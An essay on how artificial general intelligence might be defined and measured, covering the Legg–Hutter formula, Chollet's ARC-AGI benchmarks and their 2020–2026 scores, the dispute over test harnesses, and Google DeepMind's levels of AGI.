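The tasks that are easiest to score are often the easiest to pass without general ability. In the Winograd challenge, for example, a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader uses knowledge of the world to see that "it" means the trophy. The designers wanted questions that a program could not answer from statistical patterns in large amounts of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that using such patterns worked far better than anyone had expected.

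Combining tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would ...*, a critique of the Metaculus conditions, gives the example of a developer who further trains a model such as GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting network would count as unified because it could do all three tasks and explain its answers. But it might be no better at other tasks, and the extra training could make it worse at them.

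Like Fletcher and Khan, Marcus regards success on individual tasks as insufficient evidence of general intelligence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. This limits what his own list of tasks could prove. The list partly addresses the problem by requiring that the films, novels and games be new to the system, and by allowing the judges to consider how general the successful systems are. But the more the result depends on the judges' discretion, the less the list resembles an operational test. The prediction market on "weak AGI" had the same problem because its rules required industry experts to agree that AGI had arrived, and one trader objected that such experts are biased.

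The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age in September 2026 that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. Examiners can still make a specific task more informative by choosing it after the developers have finished the system, so that they can't train the system for it. The result then depends less on what the system already knows and more on how well it learns.

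## Intelligence as learning: the Legg–Hutter formula and ARC-AGI

Anyone who draws up a list of tasks has to justify the choice of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided this problem by including every task that a computer could generate. They had compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that most describe someone pursuing goals in surroundings they don't fully know. They summarized this by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that sentence into a formula.

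### The formula

In this framework an agent takes an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions work best. Legg and Hutter give the example of a player who guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, challenge or problem fits this pattern with a little imagination.

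An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward |
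| E | The set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it on a chosen "reference machine" |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the symbol is a Greek upsilon) |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that wrong. Because simpler environments have more weight, agents that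 prefer simple explanations do better on average.

Complexity is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an elaborate environment that gives every agent the full reward, even one that does nothing. This environment has a high K and therefore a low weight.

### A small example

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is excellent in the simplest one and poor in the other two, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the other two.

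| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006, or about 0.256. Agent B scores 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028, or about 0.241. A is therefore slightly more intelligent by this measure, even though B does far better in two of the three environments.

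Now suppose the complexities are 3, 2 and 5 instead. Both agents earn the same rewards as before, but B now wins by about 0.303 to 0.169.

A change of reference machine could produce this reversal. The reference machine is the idealised computer on which the programs run, and a program's length depends on which instructions that computer has built in. On a machine with a single instruction for playing chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments. Switching machines provably changes every K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But that number can be very large, and a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter set out to remove human choice from the selection of tasks, but some remains because a person has to choose the machine.

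### Why nobody can compute it

Finding K for an environment requires checking that no shorter program reproduces it. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and some environments give rewards over an unlimited period.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate but can't determine how close it is to the true value. They propose an approximation that a computer can run. The year before, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had designed an "anytime" test, which an examiner could stop at any point and still get a score. It replaced K with a computable kind of complexity and adjusted its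 difficulty to the agent. Such versions make the idea usable, but their scores depend on the particular machine or family of environments their designers choose.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, because the weights reflect an assumption about which worlds matter, and nothing guarantees that the problems people care about have short programs. Legg and Hutter concede that the razor can fail. In one of their examples, a player has earned $10 for each "yes" so far and sensibly says "yes" again, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round.

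A more basic gap is that the formula has no threshold or reference class for judging whether a given system is AGI. Nobody knows what a human would score, or how far above a thermostat's score that would be.

### Chollet's definition

No builder could prepare an agent in advance for every computable environment, but any test that people can run has a limited set of tasks, and a builder who knows roughly what they are can prepare the agent for them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, centred *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) on this problem. He argued that skill at a task is the product of intelligence and shouldn't be confused with it, since developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules.

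Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Four quantities go into the definition. Scope is the range of tasks in question. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already met. Priors are what the system knew before it started, and experience is what it has seen since. Leaving out some weighting terms, a system's intelligence is the average, over the tasks in scope, of

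generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

for the tasks that it learns to do. Imagine two programs that reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after five million. A test of skill would rank them equal. By Chollet's definition the program that needed 50 hands is far more intelligent, unless its developers had built the strategy into it, in which case its priors would be high and its score would fall.

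*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, is favorable to the definition but questions whether the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning. One speaker grants only that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, since a retired judge who is slow to pick up new software may still be very good at weighing evidence.

Chollet's definition uses the same branch of mathematics as Legg and Hutter's and is no easier to compute in full. He therefore created a practical substitute, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

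### The grid puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees usually two to six pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce the matching right-hand grid.

In a typical puzzle, the left-hand grids might show blue and red blocks scattered above a grey line, and the right-hand grids the same blocks resting on it. A person quickly sees that the blocks have fallen and draws the last grid accordingly. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives this kind of gravity as an example of a rule, along with removing everything except the largest shape. The next puzzle has a different rule, so working out gravity helps little with it.

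The design follows the definition closely. To keep priors equal, the puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, and leave out words and cultural symbols. To limit experience, they provide only a few examples. A set of puzzles hidden from developers is meant to keep the tasks new.

Version 2, from March 2025, kept the format but required longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out that a shape stands for an instruction. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2. The foundation tested the version 2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

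### The games in version 3

The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls version 3 the first major change of format since 2019. This version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning, so they have to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

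This is close to what Legg and Hutter wanted. They had complained that ordinary intelligence tests are static, measuring what someone already knows and not how they learn, and had suggested using a computer as a tireless examiner. In version 3, an in-house game studio chooses the environments instead of a formula. The studio made 135 games for the released version, 25 public and 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

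An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. For each level, the number of actions people need is divided by the number the system takes, and the result is squared. If people need 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of systems that keep trying actions until something works. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't count, and later levels carry more weight than early ones.

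The foundation had reason to worry about button-pressing. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that mapped the states of each game and searched them systematically. The program learned nothing from one game to the next, yet it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels in a preview of the benchmark, far more than the language models of the time.

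### What people score

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, though many others didn't. The human baseline used in scoring is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level, so an ordinary tester who gets stuck or takes many unnecessary actions will score well below 100%.

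The rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the foundation originally compared AI systems with the second-best of ten players and gave no credit for beating that player. It later switched to the median and added a small bonus for greater efficiency.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure is plausible. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score about 48%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90%, which seems inconsistent with how the baseline works.

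### Scores from 2020 to September 2026

The table gives the main results on the three versions. Scores on version 3 are not comparable with the others, because they measure efficiency as well as success.

| Version | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| 1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% |
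| 2 | 2025 | Winner of the competition | 24% |
| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.5% |
| 3 | By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | 99.9% |

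The winner in 2020 used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did badly for years, and making them larger barely helped. The foundation credits their later improvement to models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024.

Version 1 remained a serious challenge for about five years, and version 2 for less than a year and a half. In July 2026, Alberto extended the trend and guessed that models would saturate version 3 by the end of the year. They did so on one of the two harnesses in September.

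### Learning the puzzle or learning the genre

Chollet's definition divides what a system achieves by its priors and experience, while an ARC-AGI score measures only what it achieves. The benchmark limits the number of examples in each puzzle, but nobody outside the company that built a model knows how many similar puzzles the model saw in training.

The foundation believes that developers' models have in effect practised for versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, millions of times over. The foundation's best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. Testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles.

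The model built at Cognizant has 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models, and learned only from ARC data. By the lab's own figures, after about four hours on one chip it solved around 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1 and about 17% in version 2. It can't hold a conversation or add up a bill. A high score on version 1 therefore doesn't require general ability, which supports the complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

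Version 3 makes such practice harder because its private games differ from the public ones, but the suspicion remains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It worked out the hidden rules of a conventional game before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on the genre, although his test can't show whether Anthropic did that. ARC Prize, whose analysis The Decoder quotes, attributed the gain on its own benchmark to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be true. The same question applies to Astra's score, since Astra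 came out even later.

### The dispute over harnesses

When version 3 launched, the foundation's policy was to test models with as little surrounding software, or "harness", as possible. It had found that harnesses written for particular games didn't transfer to others. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses mostly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harnesses.

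OpenAI objected in July that the official harness was handicapping GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

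Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any paying developer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparison harder but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

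In September, ARC Prize therefore tested Astra with both the standard harness and the provider's adapter, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself in its visible replies. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
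| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beats Astra at full effort in the standard harness by 34 points. In the standard harness, effort matters a great deal, but low effort is worse than none. This is probably because a model with reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons in private and that reasoning is lost.

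So the 37-point gap seems to be mostly due to memory. Whether the software gives improper help depends on whether the test should measure memory, and the foundation hasn't been consistent about that. *ARC Prize 2025* listed memory among the new abilities that version 3 would demand, but the later description of the benchmark names only exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. If memory counts, the standard harness is the better test, because a model that needs its notes kept for it lacks an ability that people have. Otherwise, that harness unfairly handicaps models by discarding their notes as they work.

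The adapter's result seems a fair measure of what a customer can get from Astra. The added software contains no information about the games, and Astra still has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's definition of AGI also refers to "a system", which could include a model plus general-purpose memory. But 99.9% is then a score for the combination, and people should compare it with scores for other combinations. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still an eightfold increase in two months.

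Other models may gain as much from suitable software. The team behind the software project Strands Agents says that, in its own test, Opus 5 completed every level with the project's harness and scored 99.95%, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If that result holds up on the private games, more of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra comes from how testers ran them than the leaderboard suggests.

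Both of Astra's scores are above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester, though that estimate comes from the public games. Astra's score with the standard harness leaves room to doubt that it matches a competent first-time player, but less room to doubt that it matches an average one.

### Which kind of efficiency

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need much more trial and error than people to solve games. It found instead that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

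Learners use other resources besides actions, but the foundation counts only actions. It calls this choice "opinionated" and defends it as a way to compare people and machines on one scale. Measured by cost rather than actions, people did better than Astra. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Efficiency can vary even more between AI systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

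ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can". On these games, Astra currently meets that standard if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in money. The $342 may not mean much for long, because prices fall quickly.

### Saturation and the benchmark's purpose

The benchmark's makers did not take the 99.9% score as a sign that AGI had arrived, though some people did. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised Astra as a "meaningful step change", while Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had said clearly when it launched version 3 that saturation would not be proof of AGI. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

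In April, when the best model scored 0.5%, *ARC-AGI-3* already described the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions. The record therefore doesn't support the suspicion that the foundation lowered the value of its own test once a model had beaten it. The foundation's position is also logically sound. If AGI means being able to learn any skill that a human can, then learning these games is necessary but far from sufficient, because a system could master all 135 and still be unable to learn to negotiate a contract.

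ARC Prize's case is weaker for another of its aims, which is to use the official leaderboard to help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". If 0.5% in March was evidence that models were far from that level, 99.9% in September has to be evidence that they are near it, and not only that they are good at grid games.

The more consistent view is that neither score is much evidence of how far away AGI is. The foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", which means looking for things that current models can't do. A benchmark made that way will start near zero however capable the models are in other respects. A rising score shows that developers have removed a particular weakness, and how fast. This is useful to know, and in version 3 the weakness was an important one, since people constantly have to deal with unfamiliar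 situations without instructions. But nobody can infer the remaining distance to AGI from the score without knowing how many other weaknesses there are.

The series would have to end if the foundation searched hard and could no longer find tasks that untrained people can do and AI systems can't, because its method measures that gap. The foundation's current ideas for the next generation of benchmarks include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. A member of the public couldn't demonstrate either in a 90-minute session at a testing centre. If the next version tests them, a low score will no longer show that AI falls short of ordinary people, because ordinary people would fail too.

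## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Neither the Legg–Hutter formula nor ARC-AGI has a score at which a system becomes AGI. In 2023, Legg and seven other Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading systems by level instead of using a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) bases its scale on the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 for a car with no automation to 5 for one that never needs a driver. People can use the driving scale to discuss a particular car without first agreeing on what counts as self-driving.

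### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine earlier definitions of AGI or something close to it.

| Earlier definition | Their comment |
|---|---|
| The Turing test | Often shows how easy it is to fool people |
| "Strong AI", a machine that really has a mind (Searle) | Scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness |
| A system that rivals the human brain (Gubrud) | Today's models succeed without learning as people do |
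| A machine that does the cognitive tasks people typically can (Legg, Goertzel) | Which tasks, and which people? |
| A system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human (Murray Shanahan) | Rightly makes learning a requirement |
| A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Offers a yardstick, but some intelligent activity has no clear price |
| Flexible, resourceful and reliable intelligence, with five sample tasks (Marcus) | The tasks help, but passing them may not be sufficient |
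| Artificial capable intelligence (Suleyman) | Realistic tasks, but making money is a narrow goal |
| The language models of 2023 (Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig) | General, but not yet reliable enough |

They concluded that a useful definition should follow six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do and not how it does it. AGI then needs neither consciousness nor a human way of thinking.
2. Count both generality, meaning the range of tasks, and performance, meaning how well the system does them.
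3. Include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require a body.
4. Require potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it from doing so.
5. Choose tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even if they are harder to score. Psychologists call this ecological validity.
6. Mark stages along the path to AGI, not just an end point.

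Judging a system by its potential is hard to reconcile with testing it under realistic conditions. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", their third level, but add that it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images. They also recommend benchmarks that reflect performance in actual use, which would favour the lower rating. ARC Prize's testers faced a similar choice between two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra.

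### The grid

The grid combines levels of performance with two columns for generality, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
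| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, such as those who are literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few.

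Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. They considered the models Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy.

"Levels of AGI" also places some of the older definitions on the grid. Most of them fit Competent AGI, OpenAI's is closer to Exceptional AGI, and Emerging AGI satisfies Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's. The scheme's main practical benefit is to show that two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may agree about what a system can do but have different levels in mind.

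The levels are less precise than the percentiles suggest, partly because the comparison group changes. Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with unskilled people, levels 2 to 4 with skilled adults, and level 5 with everyone. This makes Emerging very broad. In drafting leases, for example, it includes both a system slightly better than someone with no legal training and one that beats 49% of property lawyers.

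Who counts as skilled is also open to interpretation. The typical person who has written some code is a much weaker programmer than the typical professional, so the same system could be Expert against one group and below Competent against the other. Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with skilled adults. They justify DALL-E 2's rating by saying that its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with people in general rather than with illustrators.

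### One model, two levels

Suppose a model performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks and at the 10th percentile on the other 40. If "most tasks" means more than half, the model is at level 4. If it means at least 90%, the model is only at level 1, because it reaches the 50th percentile, the threshold for level 2 (Competent AGI), on only 60% of the tasks. No definition of "most" puts it at level 2 or 3.

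The result can also change when an examiner edits the list of tasks. Suppose 30 of the model's strong tasks are programming exercises, and a second examiner combines them into five tasks. A third examiner keeps them separate but drops 34 of the weak tasks as too obscure.

| Task list | Tasks at the 99th percentile | Level if "most" is over half | Level if "most" is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
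| Original list | 60 of 100 (60%) | 4 | 1 |
| Programming exercises grouped | 35 of 75 (47%) | 1 | 1 |
| 34 weak tasks dropped | 60 of 66 (91%) | 4 | 4 |

The example exaggerates, but real models have jagged profiles too, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with GPT-5.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left the task list and the pass mark open. They write that passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They suggest that an examiner can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. By that standard, the model's 40 weak tasks might disqualify it, whatever share counts as "most". They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

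"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks. This would make it harder for developers to train for the test, but a system's level could change even if the system did not.

It is difficult to stay neutral when choosing tasks for the scale in *Levels of AGI*. If the tasks have to be things people value, someone must decide how much comforting a friend counts compared with fixing software. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of assumptions in debates about AGI, groups *Levels of AGI* with definitions that start from seemingly neutral goals, such as a common language for measuring progress.

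Morris and colleagues recommend that developers document the different levels a model reaches on different tasks, which would avoid much of this trouble. For the model in the example, "99th percentile on 60 tasks, 10th on 40" is far more informative than either "Exceptional" or "Emerging".

### Autonomy

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because a system's AGI level doesn't determine how much freedom people give it. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At level 1, AI is a tool under full human control, such as a grammar checker. A level 2 "consultant" does substantial work, but only when someone asks, and a level 3 "collaborator" works with a person as an equal. A level 4 "expert" directs the work while a person gives guidance or does smaller parts of it. A level 5 "agent" is fully autonomous.

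More capable systems can be given more autonomy, but designers can always choose to give them less. A school might use a very capable system only as a consultant, or ban it from exams. Morris and colleagues think this choice matters for risk, because a model that is safe in one role can be dangerous in another.

Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous (level 5) agents to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Companies already sell agents that work with little supervision, though nobody has shown that the underlying models are Exceptional. These products don't necessarily contradict the forecast, because a level 5 agent must also act as people intend without constant supervision and consult them when appropriate. Developers can release agents that lack those abilities.

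### Degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks a system can perform, but their grid divides it into only two categories, narrow and general. AlphaGo, which plays one board game, and AlphaZero, which plays several, both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels above zero.

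| Step | What the system can do | Systems they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in different domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

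The finer scale is more useful for deciding how to regulate a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a specialised agent may need rules in one sector, while a more general one can cause problems in many. Their scale also separates a self-driving car from a Go program, though the original grid classes both as narrow.

However, it doesn't solve the problem of the model with 60 strong tasks. If those tasks are spread across most domains, the model seems to belong at G.4. But the scale refers only to operating "successfully" and gives no percentile, so an examiner who accepts the 10th percentile of skilled adults as success could put the model at G.5.

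G.3 is also broad enough to include both ChatGPT-3.5 and the considerably more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish them on other scales, rating Claude higher for autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) fills the gap between the two columns differently, by adding three stages for general systems with specialist skills on the way from Emerging to Expert AGI. It places the medical systems MedPrompt and Med-Gemini in the earliest stage.

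### DeepMind's measurement framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a plan for the measurements that the grid lacks. In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of text or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

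Examiners would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private tests that an independent party has checked. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

This removes the ambiguity of "most". If a system is at the 99th percentile on six faculties and the 10th on four, its profile shows that. Burnell and colleagues say a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses.

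By the same rule, most of the human sample would probably have "significant cognitive weaknesses" too. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it can't be more than half.

The choice of tasks still matters within each faculty. Problem solving, for example, covers mathematics, programming, common sense and scientific discovery, so averaging the scores could hide a system's weakness in some of these areas behind its strength in others.

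The comparison group has also changed from adults skilled at each task to adults with a secondary education, who are easier to beat at specialist work. A system above the median on all ten faculties might therefore fall short of Competent AGI on the 2023 grid. Burnell and colleagues don't convert their profiles into the earlier levels or set a pass mark for AGI. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty.

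Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work. But if a system looks up historical dates online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would give human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't measure memory.

The framework's published profiles describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many are public and partly because they leave large gaps in areas such as attention and social cognition. To help fill the gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest on the data-science website Kaggle for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June 2026.

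Nobody appears to have published a rating of a 2026 model on the original grid. The September 2025 version of the levels paper still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but it assesses the models of September 2023. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* repeats that no public system has reached that level, but relies on sources from 2024 and 2025.

The newest models would probably rate above Emerging in mathematics, one of the weaknesses that Morris and colleagues identified in 2023. Rating them as Competent AGI would also require an agreed list of cognitive tasks and results from skilled adults on each one.

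## Checklists of human cognitive abilities

DeepMind's grid requires an agreed list of cognitive tasks, and psychology is an obvious source. Several groups have drawn up checklists of human abilities so that examiners can test a system on each one and see where it falls short of a person.

### The list from 2012

An early checklist came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, physical action, reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creating, and working with quantities. Most areas have several parts. Motivation, for example, includes putting off a reward.

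The twelve researchers did not turn this list into a single test. They thought human intelligence was too varied for any fine-grained measure, and that cognitive science could not yet supply a complete list of abilities. They also disagreed about where to begin. People who build robots usually start with perception and movement, while people who work with formal logic start with language and inference. A contest would have to prioritise some tasks, which would favour one group. The most they could agree on was Nilsson's goal of a system that can be taught any paid job.

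They offered seven scenarios in place of a test. One is the coffee test. In another, the system must learn by trial and error to play video games its developers have never seen, much as in ARC-AGI-3. In a third, set in a virtual preschool, a character called Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the examiner asks the system where Sam thinks the ball is.

Adams and colleagues also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the developers could say they were almost there. The rule doesn't specify how well the system has to do on each task. A developer could also cheat by writing a separate narrow program for every task and a switch to choose between them. Adams and colleagues' partial answer was to include many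 tasks that require learning, so that even the narrow programs would have to learn.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

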